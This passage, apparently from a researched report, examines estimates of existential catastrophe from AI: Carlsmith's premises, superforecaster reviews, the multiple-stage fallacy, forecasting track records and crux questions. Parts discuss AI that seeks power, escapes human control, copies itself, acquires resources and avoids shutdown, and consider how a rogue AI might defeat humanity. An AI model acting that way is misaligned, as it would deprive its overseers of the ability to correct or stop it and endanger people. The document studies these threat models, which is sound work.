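The total is still imprecise. When he entered his lowest and highest reasonable figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. The tenfold variation in one careful person's estimate from day to day is a large fraction of the disagreement between people, though far smaller than the gap between the two medians in the 2023 study.

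Carlsmith also worried, as skeptics do, that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go" and that visions of the future like this are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He says he tried to allow for this in his estimates. Nobody can check how much he allowed, and a skeptic who thinks such visions nearly always fail would have lowered the estimates far more.

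### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for his premises. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI, first worked separately in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. They made their final forecasts in May 2023.

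| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, working alone | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
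| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Their own overall estimate | About 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The first three premises of Carlsmith's argument are that developers will be able to build powerful planning systems, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to build. The superforecasters' final figures for these premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. If they had agreed with him about the remaining premises, their total would have been about 10%, twice his.

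They differed on the last three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, about fifty times lower. Premise 5 accounts for a factor of eight, and premises 4 and 6 for about two and a half each. The superforecasters' low total therefore comes mostly from their belief that people would prevent or contain the damage, and hardly at all from doubts about the technology.

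The complaint that the doom argument cannot be tested applies to only some of its premises. Observers can check most of the early premises as AI develops, and the superforecasters gave those premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their main disagreement is over the steps that nobody can test in advance. Estimates of 5% and 40% for premise 5 both rest on judgments about an event that has never happened.

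Carlsmith regarded premise 6 as largely an ethical question, so he was less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. Someone who gives it a 40% probability may think that people could live well in a world they no longer control, or that the AI systems in charge might use their control well.

The overall estimates do not match the products of the estimates for each premise, partly because a group's median total need not equal the product of its medians. The product can be higher or lower than the total, and both happened here. The product of the superforecasters' medians was three times their median total when they worked alone, and a fifth of it after discussion. Discussion (or the arrival of new members) lowered the estimates for the later premises and raised the total.

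The individual answers point to another reason. More than half of the original twenty-one gave a total that was the product of their six figures, but two gave far higher ones. The first put the last three premises at 7%, 5% and 6% and the total at 5%, although the six figures multiply to 0.007%. The second put them at 40%, 15% and 10% and the total at 15%, although the product was 0.4%. Both sets make more sense if these people answered the later questions without assuming that the earlier premises were true. Asked for the chance that humanity loses power *given* that AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, they may have estimated the chance that humanity loses power at all. If others misread the questions in the same way and then multiplied their figures, their totals were far too low.

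Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters some shorter questions. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40% and, given AGI by then, the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for their direct estimate on Carlsmith's argument and 0.2% from multiplying the six medians. The later deadline explains some of the difference, since it allows another 130 years for something to go wrong. But the results fit the idea that people reach lower figures when they work through more steps.

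Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters' lower figures. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, the forecasters had less of a track record on questions this far ahead, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. But he accepted that consistency required some change, because higher figures from them would have made him more worried.

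### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky replies to arguments from length that splitting a prediction into stages can make almost anything look improbable, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy (quoted in Kaufman, 2016, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*). His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave each a chance of about 50%, for a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

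Yudkowsky blames three errors:

1. People multiply the probabilities that the stages seem to have today. They should assume at each stage that every earlier one has already happened, and change their view of the world accordingly.
2. People avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who will not go above 80% for any stage will end below 11% after ten of them, whatever the evidence.
3. People treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

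Yudkowsky thinks Silver was probably picturing the late contests as they looked to him in 2015. By the time Trump reached them, he would have won many earlier ones, and Silver would have seen his chances very differently.

The error of multiplying today's probabilities is the most serious when the steps are correlated, meaning that one common cause makes all of them more or less likely. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. Either the world handles AI badly and each of six steps has a 90% chance, or it handles AI well and each has a 30% chance. Seen from today, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. The correct figure is

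½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 27%.

A forecaster can reach 27% step by step, but only by treating each step that happens as evidence about the next. If the first step happens, that is evidence that the world is handling AI badly, so the second has a 75% chance. The third then has an 84% chance, and each of the last three has between an 88% and a 90% chance. A forecaster who finds it hard to imagine being this pessimistic after three bad steps will arrive at a figure several times too low.

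Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this objection against the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies. Soares argued that the future usually surprises people, so if the first couple of stages in someone's prediction come true, that person was probably right about how AI works and deserves more trust about the remaining stages. He preferred a version with three premises, because a person who gives each premise 50% would then arrive at 12.5%, rather than the 1.6% that results from the report's six.

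Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. His report included a version with three premises, and he gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to a little under 5%. He had deliberately kept these figures consistent with his earlier ones, so the agreement shows only that he could make the two fit. In reply to Soares, he named factors that might link the steps, such as very rapid AI progress or generally incompetent governments. But he thought some steps had little to do with one another. For example, how hard it is to make AI safe depends on the technology and has no obvious connection with how well governments respond. He also pointed out that combining steps can hide how many things an outcome requires. Being struck by lightning while winning the lottery requires two unlikely events, even if it is described as one.

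Correlation can also push an estimate down. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, frightened governments might do things they would never otherwise consider. Premise 4 coming true would then make premise 5 less likely. Carlsmith's figures already allow for this in principle, because each one assumes the earlier premises. But outsiders can't tell how well he, or a superforecaster, imagined a world in which those premises were true.

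The errors on Yudkowsky's list are real, and the superforecasters' answers seem to contain examples of the first. But the Trump case is a single failure, and he chose it because it was a failure. To find out whether the method generally gives figures that are too low, someone could collect predictions of this kind about events whose outcomes are now known.

Missing routes to catastrophe are the easiest error to see in Carlsmith's report, and he lists several. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or start one by accident. Systems that lack some of his three properties might also seek power. He left out people who use obedient AI to seize power, because his subject was AI that escapes control. His 5% is therefore a minimum for AI catastrophe in general, as he says. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that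 did not fit his premises exactly. Support theory implies that most people would add too little, since people tend to give unstated possibilities too little weight.

### What must go wrong and what must go right

The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith, who treats catastrophe as conjunctive (several conditions must all hold), with Soares, who treats it as disjunctive (any one of several conditions is enough). If the conditions are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability of catastrophe is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ in the conjunctive model and 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) in the disjunctive one. Adding conditions lowers the first probability and raises the second.

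Take four things that might protect people, and suppose that each has an independent 50% chance of happening:

- Advanced AI arrives slowly enough for researchers to prepare.
- Researchers find a reliable way to make it safe.
- Every leading developer uses that method.
- Governments stop anyone who does not.

Suppose four conditions could help prevent an AI catastrophe, and each has an independent 50% chance of being met. A forecaster who asks what must go wrong may reason that any one of them would prevent catastrophe, so all four would have to fail, which has a 6% chance. A forecaster who asks what must go right may reason that people need all four, because a safe method is useless if someone ignores it and nobody can find one without enough time. This forecaster gets a 6% chance of survival and a 94% chance of catastrophe from the same four probabilities.

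| What it takes to survive | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 6% |
| Effective governments alone, or else all of the other three | 44% |
| All four | 94% |

The figures don't determine which row is right. That depends on whether each protection would be enough if all the others failed, and whether its failure would be fatal if all the others held. Neither is likely to be true of all four. Governments that could halt dangerous development for as long as necessary might be enough alone, so the middle row is more plausible than either extreme.

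Soares thinks the real situation is close to the bottom row. He gave the three premises in Carlsmith's shorter version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was too low. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would arrive later than he expected. He thought rewriting an argument with fewer steps was a poor remedy for the multiple-stage fallacy. He preferred to write out a conjunctive argument for the other side, in which survival requires several things, and then try to reconcile the two.

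Carlsmith found this advice useful but objected to Soares's own example, which listed three things that humanity needs to reach 2070. The argument depends on people needing all three, and he thought the probability of that was clearly below 100%. People might survive even if AI arrived within twenty years. Researchers who were not especially competent might still succeed if making AI safe turned out to be fairly easy.

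The multiple-stage fallacy can also occur in arguments for doom. A person who lists twenty-four things that must go right, and gives each a 95% chance, will conclude that people have a 29% chance of survival. If one underlying ability would take care of most of them, the true figure could be far higher. Multiplying the separate chances that an AI would learn hands, birds, composition and colour would likewise have underestimated its chance of painting a decent picture, because image generators learned all of these from the same training. But image generators also had years of trial and error in which a bad picture did no harm, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get no such practice with an AI system powerful enough to defeat them.

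Soares has accepted that the things people need to survive are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is. He has said that listing more problems cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged that competence. He has still put the probability of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive above 90%, because he thinks the response to COVID-19 left little doubt about how competent governments are. A forecaster who is less sure of that judgment cannot reach 90% by listing more problems.

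Some disjunctive arguments are about only one step. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) claims that AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform people, and that any one of several advantages would be enough for this. These include speed, mathematical ability, and the ability of software to run on more computers, whereas a brain cannot grow. If five advantages each had an independent 30% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 83%. If all five depended on the same uncertain fact about AI, that chance could be as low as 30%. Even a very strong argument of this type supports only part of the case for catastrophe, because the AI must also have dangerous goals and escape correction.

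### The step that matters most

Every version of the argument depends heavily on what happens after a dangerous AI system escapes human control. Carlsmith gives premise 5, which covers this step, a probability of 40%, and the superforecasters give it 5%. Soares hardly separates it from the step before. One complaint in the comments on a later essay of his was that he treated victory by an early rogue AI as nearly certain and did not list it as a premise.

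His reason is that he expects ability to arrive in jumps. An AI with 90% of a design for microscopic machines would not get 90% of the effect, because the machines would not work. He added that he could do a great deal with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If he is right, the range of ability in which an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage but could not defeat humanity is narrow. Developers would probably pass through it before anyone had learned much, so a disaster that people survive and learn from would be unlikely.

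Carlsmith replied that most technologies improve more gradually than that. The first powered aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and many years passed before one could cross the Atlantic. He found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing, and agreed that a much larger AI model might think much better than the one before it. One reader pointed out that the six-year-olds would need only about 23 years to grow up and train as engineers, leaving most of the million hours for skilled work.

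If AI ability rises gradually, smaller failures should come before any that could end human control. People would then have several chances to respond, and the top row of the table would be a better guide. If it rises in a jump, the first serious failure may end human control, so most of the protections would need to be in place beforehand. A forecaster's choice between the two calculations therefore depends largely on how abruptly they expect AI to become dangerous.

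## How accurate base-rate and causal forecasts of AI have been

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, so estimates of AI catastrophe, low or high, have no track record. But researchers have scored many shorter-term forecasts, and in some cases they also know how the forecasters reasoned.

### Training people to use base rates

The best evidence that base rates help comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that assembled the first teams of superforecasters and competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when participants gave probabilities for 199 outcomes in world affairs, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions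 stayed open for an average of 102 days.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each training lasted about 45 minutes. Probability training covered reference classes, averaging the estimates of polls, models and experts, extending past trends, and common errors such as overconfidence. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and set them out in decision trees. This approach is closer to an inside view, although the training also warned people against predicting too much change.

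Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. In their version a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are the first-year averages for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

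| Training | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Probability training and scenario training both helped, and Mellers and colleagues found that probability training helped more. That advantage is uncertain, because among participants who attempted more than 30 questions that year, probability training improved scores by 10% and scenario training by 11%. In each of the next three years, trained forecasters did 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. That is a good result for less than an hour of training, but most of the error remained.

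Teamwork made a larger difference than training. In the middle weeks of the second year's questions, untrained people working alone averaged 0.39 and trained people working alone averaged 0.36. Trained people in teams averaged 0.28, and the superforecasters, whom the project had picked for their first-year results and grouped together, averaged 0.19. A superforecaster's record therefore owes a lot to selection and teamwork, and base rates can't explain all of it.

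The probability course also taught several techniques at once, so the experiment shows that the course as a whole worked but not how much the part on reference classes contributed.

### Base rates in forecasters' explanations

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for the contribution of reference classes in what forecasters wrote. One example is a 2019 question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile that summer. One forecaster took an inside view, writing that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another took a first step toward a base rate by noting that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017.

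The researchers trained a computer model on 200 explanations, half of which used a comparison class (their term for a reference class), to detect which ones did. The model relied on words about time and quantity, such as "year", "last", "average" and "between". Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52, which made it a usable but rough detector. The researchers then ran it on explanations from two sets of tournaments and compared each forecaster's average score with their accuracy.

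The correlation between using comparison classes and being accurate was 0.18 among the 485 forecasters from the 2019 tournament. It was 0.32 over the four years of the Good Judgment Project, across 1,948 cases that count each person once per year. Squaring these correlations shows that the use of comparison classes was associated with about 3% of the variation in accuracy in 2019 and 10% in the earlier project. Though modest, this was one of the two strongest links the researchers found.

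The other strong link was with dialectical complexity, psychologists' term for the habit of weighing points that pull in opposite directions. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.20 in 2019 and 0.28 in the earlier project. The most accurate forecasters thus tended both to cite past cases and to weigh opposing points about the case in hand. Karvetski and colleagues expect the outside view to be more accurate in the long run, but they allow that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes do better than "crude comparison classes that lump together cases that do not belong together".

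Diligence could explain part of the correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy. Longer explanations mention more of everything, and in 2019 the length of a forecaster's explanations had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the comparison-class score. Comparison classes predicted accuracy better than length alone in both sets of tournaments, but forecasters who look up past cases are probably careful in other ways too. Training also had little effect on the habit. After allowing for length, it raised the model's score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so greater use of comparison classes can hardly account for all of the improvement from training.

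In its last year, the Good Judgment Project asked people to tick a box if they had used a comparison class. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.29 with the model's assessment of what they wrote, and predicted accuracy about half as well as that assessment did. People seem to be unreliable judges of their own methods, which is a reason for caution about the 2023 study of AI risk, where most of the evidence about method came from the participants themselves.

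A larger limitation is the subject matter of the questions. Of the 399 in the 2019 tournament, 70% were about politics and international relations and 4% were about technology, a category that included a possible merger between telecommunications companies. Such events have many precedents, and most questions closed within months. The tournament is solid evidence that base rates help in forecasting these events, but it gives little guidance on a technology that is changing quickly, and less on an outcome that has never occurred.

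### Forecasts over 25 years

Evidence about longer periods is scarce, partly because, as Open Philanthropy points out, long-range forecasts have often been too vague to score. The best evidence comes from a study that began in 1988, when Philip Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He repeated the exercise in 1997 and added questions on which national borders would change. The last forecasts could be checked in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

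They compared people's forecasts with two simple rules. The no-change rule gave every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gave every country on the list the same probability, the fraction of countries where the event happened. Nobody could have known that fraction in advance, so the rule had an unfair advantage. For nuclear weapons the 25-year fraction was 12%, because India, Pakistan and North Korea tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers.

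Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both rules by wide margins at 10 and 25 years, and non-specialists mostly beat them by much less. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 1, specialists averaged 0.034 over all periods and non-specialists 0.057. Specialists did better mainly because they could tell the likely countries from the unlikely ones. A base rate for the whole list gives Sweden and Pakistan the same chance, but someone who knows which governments have working weapons programmes can improve on that.

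Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes. Both groups beat the base-rate rule, but the specialists averaged 0.097 and the non-specialists 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Forecasters expected too much nuclear proliferation and too few border changes, and they underestimated border changes most clearly over the first five years. A general tendency to expect either stability or upheaval would not have worked well on both subjects.

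These results favour combining the two views. The researchers had already used something like a reference class when they drew up the list, leaving out countries such as Iceland that nobody thought likely to build a bomb. Knowledge of causes then helped to sort the remaining countries, but for AI catastrophe there is no list of comparable cases to sort.

The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997. Participants chose from probabilities in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. That scale could not have separated the skeptics' 0.12% from a figure a hundred times smaller. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects where change is uncommon but not extremely rare, with a probability between 5% and 25% over 25 years.

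They also asked how much their scores depended on how history happened to turn out. If Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, which they judged moderately plausible, the specialists' advantage would have grown. If there had been a nuclear war, it would have vanished. A single event that most people thought unlikely can therefore overturn a ranking that took 25 years to establish, and questions about extinction concern events of this kind.

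Risk is also hard to add up over long periods. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of an event with a 1% chance each year, independent of other years. Over a century, the chance that it happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Earlier research has found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and some use the yearly figure for the whole period. By the same arithmetic, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance in an average year should put it at about 7% by 2100. An estimate of 0.1% for the whole period implies a yearly risk of roughly one in 74,000.

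### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published that September, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. Three of these results are scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is the gold-level performance that AI systems achieved in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

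| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. According to the tournament report, the groups gave similar forecasts for AI's test scores in 2030. If their central forecasts for the nearer dates were also similar, the groups probably differed in how likely they thought unusually fast progress was.

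The size of the experts' advantage depends on how independent the four results are. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives a ratio of between about 2 and 4, which measures how strongly that result favours the experts' forecasts. If the results are independent, multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1. But if one development, such as a general improvement in language models, produced all four results, a forecaster who missed that development would miss all four. The fair figure would then be closer to a single ratio of 2 to 4 than to 65.

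Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Simply assuming that new technologies advance quickly would have produced the same pattern, so the AI results are not clear evidence that the experts understood AI better. The results also fit the suspicion of hype that McCluskey encountered among his fellow superforecasters. That suspicion was a base rate for exaggerated claims, and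 it was a poor guide to AI but a better one to hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions, the institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the groups. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts answering questions in their own field did about as well as the superforecasters. Both far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, around the third percentile.

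### No change and the trend continues

Individual participants did not beat either of two rules that need no judgment: the no-change rule, which forecasts that everything will stay as it is, and the trend rule, which extends the recent rate of change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

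The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. The two rules give nearly the same answer on such questions. The result also combines all 38 questions, so it is a poor guide to how well the rules did on AI alone. The no-change rule must have done badly on the language tests, because scores rose further than either group expected.

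Predicting no change and extending the past trend are both outside views, because both base the forecast on the record. They give about the same forecast for a quantity that has barely changed in decades, such as the number of nuclear-armed states. For AI, the forecasts diverge quickly. Suppose a system answers 20% of a test correctly one year and 40% the next. For two years later, the no-change rule forecasts a score of 40%, while extending the gain of 20 points a year gives 80%.

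Like a base rate, the trend rule leaves the forecaster a choice, in this case which measure to extend. In the same example, the share of wrong answers fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. If it keeps falling by a quarter each year, the score after two more years will be 66%. Extending the growth in the odds of a right answer gives 83%. These two methods and the straight-line trend use the same two data points, and their forecasts differ by up to 17 points, although all are far above the latest score of 40%.

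The phrase "outside view" therefore covers opposite expectations about AI. A person who reasons that the world seldom changes much and a person who extends the recent rise in test scores are both relying on the past record. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks also extended a trend. On human extinction, however, the two rules again agree on zero, because there have been no extinctions and so there is no trend in their number. A forecaster who uses the trend rule throughout could accept the first step of the causal argument for AI catastrophe, that very capable AI will arrive, and still put the chance of the catastrophe close to zero.

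Forecasts from other sources suggest that crowds can do better than simple rules on AI. The forecasting platform Metaculus analysed its own AI questions and concluded that its combined predictions robustly beat naive baselines. It was responding in part to a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no questions were close to chance, based on a Brier score of 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfect. That score is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, but it is less impressive against a base rate. If 29% of the events in a set occur, a forecaster who says 29% every time will score 0.206. How good the score looks therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and Metaculus has an interest in its forecasts looking accurate.

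The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a newer panel about the future of AI. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress, even though these experts had seen the advances that surprised the tournament's participants three years earlier. This is some reason to think the error of 2022 was more than bad luck. People may adjust their forecasts of a steep trend toward what seems normal, even when they know the trend well. The finding concerns the median, however, and the experts who expected faster progress may have been more accurate.

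### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on all the questions that had resolved and their risk estimates, although the group with the higher risk estimates had come closer on AI progress. It divided participants into four equal groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

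This result also weakens the case for low estimates from reciprocal scoring, which depends on people who predict others' forecasts well also predicting events well. So far, the people who predicted events best do not lean consistently toward low or high estimates. The 38 questions are a small sample, mostly of slow-moving quantities, and later results could still show a link in either direction.

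Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark scores would test only part of the causal argument. The scores are evidence about the first of its four steps, that AI will exceed human abilities, but much weaker evidence about the other three, which concern the systems' goals, society's response and the means to cause a catastrophe. Real incidents involving AI systems are more direct evidence about those three.

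Forecasters who agreed on the first step could still be far apart on the total. The two invented forecasters gave each of the four steps a 20% and a 70% chance respectively, for totals of 0.16% and 24%. If benchmark results convinced both that AI far beyond human ability is certain to arrive, their totals would rise to 0.8% and 34%, and the higher estimate would still be more than 40 times the lower one. In a real example, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report were more confident than he was about the technology but far less worried about the outcome.

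The best reply on behalf of people concerned about AI catastrophe is that the steps may not be independent. If AI is improving faster than experts expect, researchers and governments have less time to prepare, so a forecaster who raises their estimate for the first step should probably raise it for the third too. How much to raise it depends on how they expect institutions to behave under pressure, and no benchmark measures that behavior. Forecasters can also predict test scores well by extending a curve, without understanding why AI systems improve or what they would do with more ability.

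The absence of an AI catastrophe so far also gives the skeptics little support. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of one by 2030 at 0.01%, and the AI experts put it at 0.35%. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts 99.65%, which would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.003 to 1.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one of them could separate the groups more clearly. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one on when AGI arrives, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

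## What evidence each side says would change its estimate

Benchmark scores are weak evidence about catastrophe, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked the skeptics and the concerned participants in its 2023 study for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, then expanded a few into questions that took about an hour.

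For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers calculated the estimate for the other case, because the three figures have to be consistent. If C is the event and U is the catastrophe, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C).

Suppose a concerned forecaster's estimate is 25%, and they think there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%. Their estimate must then rise to 29.7% if the event does not happen, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

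The formula also means that nobody can, without contradiction, expect their estimate to rise on average. One skeptic said that events over the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing their estimate, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic then realised that the current estimate might be too low and multiplied it by ten, to 0.00001%.

### Value of information

The value of information is how much a forecaster expects an estimate to change, up or down, after learning an answer. In the example, the estimate has a 20% chance of falling by 18.8 percentage points and an 80% chance of rising by 4.7, so the average change is 7.5 points.

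Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their formula is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Calculating it with base-10 logarithms reproduces the study's figures. In the example, D is 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013.

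That number means little unless compared with the most any answer could be worth. Learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to someone who puts the probability at 25%, so this question is worth about 5% of the maximum. That is close to the result for the concerned group, where the median value of each person's most informative question was 5.3% of their maximum.

The equivalent figure for skeptics was 9.5%. For example, someone at 1% would have this figure if they saw a 20% chance of an event that would raise their estimate to 3.37%, and would otherwise lower it to 0.41%. The average change is less than one percentage point, but someone at 1% has little uncertainty to remove. Comparing each answer with the maximum also gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Without that step, even the logarithmic formula gives a move from 15% to 18% almost nine times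 the weight of a move from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### The strongest cruxes

The table gives median answers for seven of the questions, all with a deadline around 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's views.

| Event | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics' risk estimate if yes / if no | Concerned: chance | Concerned risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
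| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system that sought power | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 17.8% |
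| Major powers declare war on each other | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.1% | 5% | 17% / 23.4% |

The two groups were uncertain about different things. Four of the concerned group's five most informative questions were about alignment or the abilities of misaligned AI. The skeptics focused more on lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power, which fits their doubt that AI could kill everyone or would try to.

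Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are released, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

With only eleven people in each group, the rankings are uncertain. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the original participants. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top. Among skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the samples, and the order of most of the rest was largely noise.

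### The evaluation crux

The question that would bring the groups closest together concerns METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests whether leading AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. It was called ARC Evals at the time of the study. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can do all of the following:

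- make effective plans for copying themselves without human help;
- acquire the money, computing power or other resources they need;
- avoid being shut down when operating outside a controlled environment.

The models would have to show these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, which made 121 pairs. For each pair, they calculated each question's "value of discrimination", the expected reduction in the distance between the two estimates once the question is answered. The evaluation question, in its short or long form, had the highest value for 49 pairs, and no other question did so for more than seven.

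Their worked example is a pair in the middle of the range, Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (concerned):

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a positive finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate without one | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

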